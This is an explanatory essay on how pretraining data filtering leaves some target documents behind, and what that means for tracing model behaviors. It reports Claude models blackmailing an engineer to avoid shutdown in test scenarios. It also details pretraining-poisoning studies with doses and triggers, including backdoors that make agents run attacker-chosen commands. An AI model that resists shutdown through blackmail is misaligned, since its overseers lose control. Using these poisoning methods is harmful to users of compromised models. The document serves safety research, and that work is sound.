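# Can pretraining filtering rule out a source of model behavior when some documents survive the filter?

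## What does a filtering experiment test, and why do missed documents matter?

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen documents from the text used to first train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers mostly filter to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, out of their models. Researchers also filter to find what causes a behavior. They remove one kind of document, train a model on the rest, and see whether the behavior goes away. This second use requires a more thorough filter. If a few documents get through, a developer's model knows slightly more than planned, but a researcher may draw the wrong conclusion about where the behavior came from.

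### Why anyone would look for a behavior's source in web text

Developers train modern language models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes these stages for a family of six open models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In pretraining, an untrained model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage uses most of the computing power and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. Midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining, continues the same prediction task on better data, about 1.9 trillion tokens for that model. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on demonstrations of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which a checker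 scores the model's attempts and training favors the ones that score well.

When a model misbehaves, there are reasons to look for the source in pretraining as well as in post-training, the stage where developers set out to shape its conduct. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes one reason, the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. On this account, a model learns many personas during pretraining, and post-training elicits one of them and refines it into the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support by studying persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Vectors that the researchers extracted before post-training still steered the same model after it, although each stage of post-training changed how the model expressed the traits.

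If traits form that early, a disposition may come from particular documents. A disposition here means a broad tendency that shows across many situations, such as deceptiveness, as opposed to a piece of knowledge or a response to one trigger. The most commonly suspected source is writing about misbehaving AI. The web has a lot of it, from novels about murderous computers to technical essays on how an AI might deceive its makers. Because a chatbot's instructions usually identify it as an AI, the model might predict that "an AI assistant" behaves like the AIs in its training text, and then act that way. Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) gave this worry its usual name, self-fulfilling misalignment.

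Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, came to suspect the same thing about its own models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in post-training. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, while the test gave the model tools and a plot. They hypothesize that the model, lacking relevant safety training, fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. As evidence, they point out that models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The company's public post, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, more bluntly named "internet text that portrays AI as evil" as the original source.

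Kutasov and colleagues tested the idea by training a model on additional, invented stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved less. The result shows that stories can change the behavior, but not that the sinister stories already in the corpus caused it. To test that, researchers would have to remove the sinister stories.

### The experiment, step by step

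A filtering experiment compares the behavior of two models that are trained the same way, except that researchers remove a chosen kind of document from one model's training data.

A filtering experiment starts by defining the documents the filter should remove. This is easiest for technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model ignorant of weapons-related biology, and they could start from an existing collection of 24,453 papers. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medical text as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous skills. Writing about misbehaving AI is much harder to define. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered for it by targeting any text that puts an intelligent non-human entity in conflict with people.

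Next the researchers score every document in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues had 409,935,485 documents in the main pretraining stage alone, too many for people to read, which makes methods that need little computation attractive. Their main filter was a list of 6,178 technical terms, and any document that contained at least two of them counted as a hit. In a less strict version, a classifier (a small language model that they had trained on labelled examples) then reviewed the hits and restored some of them. Tice and colleagues relied on keywords alone. Their filter removed any document that mentioned Skynet, OpenAI or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "deceives".

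A classifier gives each document a number, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which documents go. Moving it changes a lot. In the midtraining data of O'Brien and colleagues, a threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the documents, and a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%. Two quantities describe the trade:

- Recall is the share of target documents that the filter catches. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98% on labelled test documents, so it missed two target documents in every hundred.
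- Precision is the share of removed documents that really were target documents. The same list scored between 44% and 58%, depending on the test set, so about half of what it removed was innocent.

A lower threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Researchers who want to test a cause tend to accept that loss, as Tice and colleagues openly did. They adjusted their list until it caught all 230 relevant documents they had labelled by hand while removing less than 10% of the training data.

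After filtering, researchers have to replace the lost text. Otherwise the filtered model would train on less data, and any difference in behavior might come from that. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, so that both models got the same number of examples. Tice and colleagues had 453.5 billion of 500 billion tokens left, and made up the difference by drawing again at random from the remaining documents. As a result, each remaining document, including any target document the filter missed, appears about 1.1 times on average in the refilled corpus.

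The researchers then train models from scratch on the two datasets, with the same architecture and number of tokens. Training is the expensive step. Tice and colleagues estimate that a complete run for a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) uses about 20,000 GPU hours and costs about $35,000. They could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds, so they could not measure how much two identically trained models would differ by chance.

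Last comes the comparison. For knowledge, an exam will do. Chen and colleagues gave both models multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing earns 25%, and reported how much of the advantage over guessing survived:

(filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

Their unfiltered model scored 33.7% and their filtered model 30.8%. Those scores are 8.7 and 5.8 points above a 25% baseline, so filtering removed a third of the advantage. Dispositions need a different sort of test. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action, and counted how often each model picked the misaligned one. They asked every question in eight versions because models are sensitive to wording and to the order of the options. Both teams also tested unrelated abilities, since a filter could change a model's behavior by damaging the model generally.

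Researchers developed most of these filtering methods to remove dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggested using them against misalignment too, by filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, along with documents that encourage such behavior. The method is the same when the target is a disposition rather than knowledge, but the result is harder to interpret.

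### What a null result can mean

In a null result, the behavior does not measurably change. The AI experiment would have produced one if both models had chosen the misaligned action 45% of the time, but the rate fell from 45% to 31%. A null result does not by itself show that the removed documents did not influence the behavior.

The trouble is that the filter did not remove all of them. Surviving documents are the target documents that the filter missed and the model trained on. *DETER* (2026) gives a recent figure for a medical filter. With the threshold at the point where the classifier does best on F1, a standard score that balances recall against precision, 15% of the medical documents would stay in the corpus. The arithmetic is simple:

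surviving documents = (1 − recall) × target documents in the corpus

If a corpus holds a million target documents, even a filter with 98% recall misses 20,000 of them, and the model trains on all 20,000.

Whether 20,000 is a lot depends on the dose-response curve, which plots how strongly a behavior appears against the number of target documents in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lies in 5% of test conversations when its training data contains no stories about lying machines, 20% when it contains a hundred, 40% when it contains a thousand, and still 40% when it contains a million. This curve reaches saturation, the point beyond which more documents change nothing, at around a thousand stories.

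A filtering experiment measures this curve at two points: the full number of target documents and the number that survived the filter. In the invented case, those are a million and 20,000. The model lies 40% of the time at both, so the experiment returns a null result even though the stories account for seven-eighths of the lying. A behavior unconnected to the stories would also return a null result, because its curve is flat from zero. A null result can therefore mean either that the source does not matter or that the surviving documents were enough to produce the full effect. The two curves differ only between zero and 20,000 documents, where the experiment takes no measurements. Filling in that range is expensive because each extra point requires pretraining another model.

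Missed documents can hide an effect of filtering but cannot by themselves create one, so they do not undermine a positive result. If the filtered model behaves differently, something in the removed text mattered, and the surviving documents can only have made the difference smaller than it would have been under a perfect filter. Low precision makes the cause a little less certain, because it might lie in the non-target documents that the filter also removed.

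The fewer documents it takes to instill a behavior, the more seriously we should take the second reading. If it took hundreds of thousands, a decent filter would settle most questions. But studies of poisoned documents, which an attacker plants in training data to make the model learn a chosen behavior, give reason for concern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 were enough for one such behavior in models of very different sizes.

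### Two hypotheses about the number of documents

According to the fixed-count hypothesis, it takes roughly the same number of documents to instill a behavior regardless of corpus size. If a thousand documents are enough in a small corpus, about a thousand are enough in one a hundred times larger, even though they make up a fraction a hundred times smaller.

According to the proportional hypothesis, a behavior depends on the share of relevant training data that shows it. For an AI's conduct, the relevant data would be text about how AIs behave, and the mix of good and bad examples in that text would roughly determine how badly a model behaves. Adding good examples would then reduce bad behavior even if every bad example stayed in.

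Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether the number of documents needed to produce a behavior is fixed or grows with scale, and the interpretation of a null result depends on the answer. Suppose a corpus contains a million documents about AI behavior, 600,000 of which show an AI behaving badly. A filter with 98% recall leaves 12,000 bad examples. If it removes none of the other 400,000 documents, the bad share drops from 60% to about 3%. Under the proportional hypothesis, the behavior should fall steeply, so a null result would be strong evidence that these documents were not the cause. Under the fixed-count hypothesis, if a thousand documents are enough for the full effect, the surviving 12,000 are twelve times as many as needed, so we should expect a null result even if the documents were the whole cause. Getting below a thousand would require recall above 99.8%.

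## How many target documents does an imperfect filter leave behind?

As an example, a corpus of 500 million documents might contain 500,000 target documents, or one in a thousand. These are round numbers, but they are close to those of real corpora. The main pretraining corpus of O'Brien and colleagues held about 410 million documents, and narrow subjects take up shares of this order. Marosi and Antal (2026) found in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that Chinese made up 0.15% of web text, code in the programming language Rust 0.22% and astronomy 0.53%.

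A filter with 98% recall catches 490,000 of the targets, and the model trains on the other 10,000. A useful yardstick for that number is the 250 planted documents of Souly and colleagues. To leave fewer than 250 targets out of 500,000, a filter can miss no more than one in 2,000:

required recall = 1 − (tolerable survivors / target documents in the corpus) = 1 − 250/500,000 = 99.95%

The 98% filter leaves forty times too many target documents. It would have been good enough for a small corpus, because the number of target documents grows with the corpus while the number that can acceptably remain stays the same.

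| Documents in the corpus | Target documents (0.1%) | Survivors at 98% recall | Recall that leaves 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5,000 | 100 | 95% |
| 50 million | 50,000 | 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 500 million | 500,000 | 10,000 | 99.95% |
| 5 billion | 5 million | 100,000 | 99.995% |
| 50 billion | 50 million | 1 million | 99.9995% |

Current models fall in the lower rows of the table. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 billion documents at the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, about 1,200 tokens. If one document in a thousand were a target, a filter would need 99.998% recall to leave fewer than 250 targets.

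Refilling the corpus after a 10% cut raises the number of target documents left from 10,000 to about 11,000. In general, the density of targets falls to (1 − recall) / (1 − share of the corpus removed) of its original value. Refilling therefore has little effect when targets are rare but a large one when they are common. Marosi and Antal faced an extreme case when they filtered out chess games in which a player is in check, because about 94% of games include a check. By their formula, a filter with 98% recall still leaves 26% of the original density of such positions, and getting down to 3% takes a recall of about 99.8%.

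### How to check a filter that good

Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all the target documents in a corpus. Researchers instead estimate it by running the filter on known target documents and counting how many it catches.

The size of that collection limits what researchers can conclude. If a filter misses a share m of all targets, the chance that it catches all n test documents is (1 − m)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n exceeds about 3/m. So if the filter catches all n, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the "rule of three". To show a miss rate under 0.05%, researchers need 3/0.0005 = 6,000 labeled target documents with no misses, or about 9,500 with one miss.

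Finding 6,000 targets by random sampling would require labeling 6 million documents, because the example corpus has one target per thousand documents. *DETER* describes a random sample of 50,000 web documents, which is large for this literature. A sample of that size from the example corpus would contain about 50 targets. Even if the filter caught all 50, its miss rate could still be 6%, which would leave 30,000 survivors.

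Researchers could also skip measuring recall and audit the filtered corpus directly, by reading random documents and looking for targets the filter missed. If 250 targets survive among 500 million documents, that is one in 2 million, and by the same rule the auditors must read about 6 million documents without finding a target to put the number of survivors below 250. At a minute per document, this takes 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of full-time work. Both methods need about 6 million documents because the sample must be large enough to have held about 6,000 targets before filtering.

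Smaller audits can still detect a mediocre filter. If 10,000 targets survive, one document in 50,000 is a target, and finding no targets in 150,000 audited documents is enough to rule out that rate.

The obvious way to check 6 million documents is to have a language model read them, but the model will make errors too. If it wrongly flags one document in a thousand, people have 6,000 to check by hand, which is manageable. The documents it misses are a harder problem. The annotator in *DETER*, a 30-billion-parameter model that voted five times on each document, reached an F1 score of 0.89 against 300 documents that the researchers had labeled themselves. That score is respectable but not nearly good enough to certify a miss rate of one in 2,000. And if the annotator misses the same kinds of documents as the filter, the audit won't find them, however many are left.

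### What the published figures measure

O'Brien and colleagues report the recall of their keyword list twice, as 98.02% and 98.21%. Both figures come from test documents that resemble the ones they used to build the list. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 biology papers, then tested the list on held-out papers and on versions of them that another model had rewritten as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. Including rewritten papers was sensible, but they probably keep most of their technical vocabulary, which is all the list detects.

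The higher figure comes from a test that adds real web documents, but the test doesn't measure how many targets the list misses in ordinary web text, which makes up most of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues took the added documents from those the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The counts are consistent with this. Recall of 98.02% on 9,782 papers and rewrites means about 194 misses, and adding 1,027 certain hits while keeping the same 194 misses gives recall of 98.21%.

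The 44% precision reported with the 98% depends on how many innocent documents the researchers put into the test. The list was much less precise on the web text itself. The labeling model judged only about 11% of some 75,000 flagged web documents to be targets, so if those documents are typical, nearly nine in ten of the removed documents were innocent.

This also allows a rough estimate of how many targets survive in a real corpus. The list flagged 8.42% of 410 million documents, or about 34.5 million. If 11% of them were targets, the list caught about 3.9 million targets. If it also caught 98% of the targets in web text, which nobody has checked, then about 80,000 targets got through.

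The classifier in the less strict version could only increase this number, because it restores some of the flagged documents and never checks the unflagged ones. The recalls of successive stages like these multiply, so two stages that each catch 98% of the target documents they receive catch about 96% together.

The only published recall figure for filtering out writing about misbehaving AI is 100%, but Tice and colleagues tuned their list on the same 230 documents they tested it on, so the figure doesn't show how much the list would miss elsewhere. Even if the 230 had been a random sample that played no part in building the list, the rule of three would only put the miss rate below 1.3%, which allows up to 6,500 survivors in the example corpus. The documents were also easy to recognize, since they came mainly from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from two collections of writing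 on AI safety. The researchers may well be right that the list catches nearly all negative portrayals of AI, but that claim rests on their judgment.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labeled documents at all, so they had Claude write some. For the harmful ones, a version of Claude without refusal training answered questions from WMDP, an exam on weapons-related knowledge, and for the harmless ones Claude answered ordinary science questions. On these documents their chosen classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94. The formula for F1 shows how much that leaves open about recall:

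F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 0.94 fits any recall between 89% and 100%, depending on the precision. In the example corpus, anywhere from 0 to 57,000 target documents could therefore survive the filter. They also read a sample of the flagged documents and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This checks only precision, because the documents the filter missed are not among those it flagged.

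Chen and colleagues' results give a reason to distrust scores on synthetic documents. A larger classifier scored higher on the test, at 0.96, but the filter stopped working when they added this classifier to the pipeline as a second stage. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the ones Claude wrote.

The test in *DETER* is the most reliable of the four because its documents were sampled at random from the corpus that the researchers later filtered. In that test, the widest cut caught 99% of medical documents. At that rate, 5,000 target documents would remain in the example corpus.

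### Which documents get through

Some target documents are harder to catch than others. The arithmetic so far has ignored this, and the published figures are too optimistic as a result. Suppose that 475,000 of the 500,000 targets are explicit, and the filter catches 99.9% of them. The other 25,000 are oblique in some way, and it catches 60%. Then 475 explicit documents and 10,000 oblique ones survive. Researchers who test the filter only on explicit documents will measure 99.9% recall and expect 500 survivors, when there are more than 10,000, almost all of a kind they never tested.

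The simplest kind of oblique document makes its point without the expected words. A short story in which a ship's computer falsely reports that there is plenty of oxygen could get past the keywords of Tice and colleagues. A robot story in Russian would also pass, unless the filter includes Russian terms. English-language corpora contain few such documents, but under the fixed-count hypothesis a few are enough.

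Other targets appear inside documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Its developers trained it on English documents, some of which quoted a sentence or two of French, and it still picked up basic French. A filter that judges whole documents will usually keep an English essay with one French quotation, and it should if precision matters. Many classifiers read only part of each document. The one that Marosi and Antal used on web text read the first 512 tokens, so it missed any later change of subject.

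How much that classifier left behind also depended on the subject. Marosi and Antal lowered the threshold to remove as much of three subjects as they could. At best, 1% of the Chinese text, 3% of the Rust code and 10% of the astronomy remained. To go lower, they had to remove the labeled documents directly. Chinese has its own script and Rust its own syntax, but astronomy overlaps with physics, space news and science fiction. In the example corpus, these remainders would be 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 documents. The classifier was simple and a better one would leave less behind, but I expect the three subjects to stay in the same order.

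Writing that might teach a disposition is even harder to delimit than writing about astronomy. Reasonable people would disagree about whether the target documents include a review of *The Terminator*, a news report about a chatbot that insulted a customer, or an essay that describes deceptive AI in order to argue that fears of it are overblown. Filters disagree too. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran several widely used filters for toxic language on the same web text. Of the sentences that one classifier flagged as harmful, another flagged only 35.8%. Some of the difference must be error, but the two classifiers also seem to detect different things, so each has poor recall when measured against the other's labels.

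The definition of a target document can also be wrong. If a model learns deceptiveness from stories about lying humans, a filter for text about lying machines might have perfect recall and still leave the whole source in place. The same problem can arise when the filter targets knowledge. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a skill without containing the knowledge the classifier looks for. A classifier trained to recognize a subject will let such text through, and no audit that uses the same definition can find it.

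### What higher recall costs

*DETER* gives an idea of how much non-target text a filter removes, with figures for one medical classifier at three settings. The precision in the middle row is calculated from the F1 score, and the last column applies each recall to the example corpus.

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Survivors out of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-scoring 5% of tokens | 51% | 94% | 245,000 |
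| Threshold with the best F1 | 85% | about 72% | 75,000 |
| Remove the top-scoring 20% of tokens | 99% | 45% | 5,000 |

For every 100 medical documents in the corpus, the middle setting misses 15 and removes about 33 non-medical documents, while the widest misses one and removes about 121. Reducing the misses further, from one in 100 to one in 2,000, would presumably remove far more non-medical documents, because the medical documents still missed are the ones the classifier scores as least medical.

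Medicine is also a common subject in that corpus, which makes the precision higher than it would be for a rare subject. When targets are rare and a filter discards a lot of text, almost everything it removes is non-target text. If a filter discards 10% of the example corpus, it discards 50 million documents. At most 500,000 of them can be targets, so its precision cannot exceed 1%.

The AI filter of Tice and colleagues removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Their examples of removed documents include a report on a public discussion about military uses of AI, and a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free course on making friends at work but includes a guest briefly imagining humans at war with an equally intelligent species. The terms that most often triggered the filter included "Machine Learning", "Transformers" and "Neural Networks". So the filtered data contained less about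 misbehaving AI, and also much less about AI of any kind.

A filter can wrongly remove some kinds of text more often than others, in ways unrelated to its purpose. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a common list of obscene words that filters use to drop sentences. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women in their sample and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men, partly because it contains many sexual terms. Such side effects add differences between models that a researcher wants to differ in only one respect.

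Better classifiers reduce the trade-off, but they need more computing power. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes a similar problem in finding useful factual documents to keep. Its developers trained a small classifier and one sixteen times larger. The two got similar test scores but disagreed about many of the documents that the larger one rated highest, so the scores had hidden quite different misses. Adding those documents to the training data improved the model. Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU hours, ten times what Tice and colleagues used to train a model. The developers instead used a cascade of filters that needs less computing power and keeps about 95% of the relevant documents. A filter that removed targets with 95% recall would leave 25,000 of them in the example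 corpus.

Rathi and Radford propose removing single tokens instead of whole documents, to get more recall for the same loss of innocent text. They labeled medical tokens, trained a classifier to find them, and hid those tokens from the model while it trained on the rest of each document. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, this damaged knowledge of neighboring subjects such as biology less than document filtering did. It also handles the French quotation in the English essay. It is less clear how token filtering would work for a disposition, because the deceit in a story about a deceptive robot may lie in the plot rather than in any particular sentence.

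## How many documents does it take to plant a backdoor in pretraining?

The best evidence on how many surviving documents are enough to instill a behavior comes from poisoning experiments, because researchers write the documents and know exactly how many they put into the corpus. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare string of characters. Backdoors are easy to measure because models trained on clean data almost never show the planted behavior, so researchers can attribute nearly all of it to the poisoned documents.

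### The earlier assumption of a fixed share

Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did so in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the first test of whether poisoned pretraining data can compromise a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the tokens. They planted four behaviors, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors that made the model respond to a trigger by writing gibberish, repeating the private instructions in its prompt, or complying with a harmful request. The fourth, a preference for one product or for a false fact, needed no trigger. Ordinary safety training removed the compliance with harmful requests, but the other three behaviors were still measurable after post-training.

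For the gibberish backdoor, they also tried smaller doses. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, so a filter that caught nine-tenths of the poisoned documents at the 0.1% dose would have made almost no difference. The lowest share that clearly worked was 0.001%. But all the models trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.001% is a million, so the results could not show whether a corpus ten times larger would need ten million poisoned tokens.

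### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. The corpora therefore grew with the models, from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount, so the smallest corpus held 6 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

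The planted behavior was again gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it with perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 50 means that it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Each poisoned model continued 300 passages with the trigger and without it, and the researchers took the difference in average perplexity per token. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by that point the text has noticeably degraded.

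The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 and with 500. At the end of training, the increase in perplexity exceeded 200, four times the threshold for a successful attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. If success depended on the poisoned share of the corpus, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the effect of 250 on the smallest.

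The researchers also tested the models during training. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in models of every size, most consistently in the runs with 500. These tests are useful because the three doses alone place the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents and don't show whether 150 would be enough.

Model size and corpus size grew together, so a bigger model learning more from each example might have offset any dilution of the poison in a bigger corpus. The runs with half and double the usual text address this by changing the corpus while keeping model size fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller models.

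### More clean data around the same poison

To vary the mixture more widely without pretraining dozens more models, the researchers used Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints from many points in training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. At every percentage, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far.

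The amount of clean text before the poison also mattered little. Copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and very near the end all learned the language switch after four batches of only poisoned samples. A batch is the group of samples a model processes before each update of its parameters. Each batch had 1,024 samples, so each copy was trained on about 4,100 poisoned samples, many more than 250. This may be partly because the model needed more poisoned samples when they filled more of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the switch depends on the number of successive updates that include some poisoned text.

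Surviving documents would rarely be crowded in this way. After a filter with 98% recall, they make up one in every 50,000 documents in the example corpus, so two would seldom land in the same batch. This evidence suggests that a model learns most from each surviving document when they are spread out like this.

Souly and colleagues found the same independence from the amount of clean data in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when they raised the amount of data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the language switch, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. In the formulas they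 fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so a hundredfold increase in data adds only about three to five poisoned examples. They warn that other formulas would fit the same points.

The Llama experiments are a limited test of dilution because the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, which were unrelated to the poisoned examples. The clean examples closest to the poisoned ones were refusals of harmful requests, and there were always as many of these as there were poisoned examples.

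*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) later found the same main result in fine-tuning. Across 161 runs on an agent behavior, success tracked the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, and no run succeeded with fewer than 750.

The required number is constant only with respect to the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, the number of examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90. Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which the prompt contained a trigger and the model gave obsolete, 19th-century names for birds. The model then took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions with the trigger. When the researchers added 20,000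 training examples with modern bird names and no trigger, that rate rose to 71.9%.

The effect was nine times stronger even though the number of poisoned examples had not changed and their share had fallen from 100% to about 3%. Clean examples strengthened the effect only when they resembled the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, so this is not evidence against a threshold. It does mean that the effect of surviving documents can depend on the clean documents around them, and low-precision filters remove many of those too.

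### What the figure of 250 leaves open

In its post about the study, Anthropic, whose researchers took part in it, limited the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Both behaviors that the researchers planted in pretraining are narrow, in that a particular input triggers a particular kind of output, and the poisoned documents contain both the input and the output. Souly and colleagues leave to later work whether more complex behaviors require more documents.

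The range of data is also modest by current standards. Among the models trained on the usual amount of text, the largest corpus was about 22 times the size of the smallest, or 43 times if runs with half that amount are included. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, 58 times the largest of those corpora. A requirement that looks flat over a factor of 43 could still rise slowly, but most filters would still miss too many documents. If the requirement rose from 250 documents to 1,000 at 15.1 trillion tokens, a filter would still need a recall above 99.9% on a corpus with millions of target documents.

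The study's evidence is weakest on whether the backdoor persists. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, and the language switch slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples, but they had only three cases to compare and did not draw a general rule. They also simulated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. In Pythia, 250 updates nearly eliminated the backdoor. In GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 100 examples weakened it considerably. This training directly targeted the planted behavior, which a developer could do only by knowing roughly what that behavior was. Ordinary post-training is less targeted, and the 72 models did not go through it.

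Researchers often compare finished assistants in filtering experiments, but it could take far fewer documents to instill a behavior during pretraining than to leave a trace of it in the assistant.

### Backdoors that survive training as an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor persists through a full sequence of post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to post-train each model into an agent, which carries out requests by issuing commands on a computer. Post-training had three stages: demonstrations, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose.

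The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command. They reasoned that an attacker gets many chances with a deployed agent and needs only one to work. By this measure, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary-looking trigger that users' own requests might contain, and on 10.5% with a rare string as the trigger. The success rates per attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%, respectively. Agents without poison in their pretraining never produced the command.

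Post-training hardly weakened the stronger backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after the demonstrations, 91.3% after the preference training and 92.7% at the end. Larger models also retained more of the backdoor. At the same dose and on the same amount of text, the success rate was 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent and 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. These are averages, and chance had a large effect on individual runs. The three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

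The researchers then lowered the poisoned share of the data for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, with one run at each lower share. Success fell from 20.0% at a share of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably due to chance. The 20.0% was also the highest result from three runs at 0.1%, the lowest of which was 3.8%. Still, the agents never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so even 2,500 documents seem to have had some effect.

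All these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 2,500 documents were always 0.0005% of the corpus, and the design cannot separate the count from the share. Hu and colleagues also ran some models on corpora scaled to their size, at about 25 tokens per parameter. Here are their results for the rare trigger, after all post-training, with one run behind each figure:

| Model and corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
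|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not reported | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | not reported | 1.4% | 0.8% |

In the last column, the count stays the same while the share falls from 0.07% to 0.01%. The three figures are neither similar, as they should be if only the count mattered, nor declining from top to bottom, as they should be if only the share mattered. With single runs and so much variation between seeds, the table isn't enough to choose between these two explanations.

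It does show that 250 documents are not always enough. That dose produced no successes, and it also produced none in the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-looking trigger. It is unclear whether the small doses failed to instill the backdoor or whether post-training erased it. Before post-training, the models had not yet learned the request format used in the test, so success was low at that stage even where the backdoor later turned out to be strong.

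This result is more encouraging for filtering than that of the 72 models. At 0.1%, the corpus held about 500,000 poisoned documents. A filter with 90% recall would have left about 50,000 and, judging by the single runs above, reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. A researcher would therefore have found the cause even with a mediocre filter. By contrast, the gibberish backdoor would have survived a filter with 99.9% recall, which would have left about 500 documents.

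### Documents that state a rule and documents that show it

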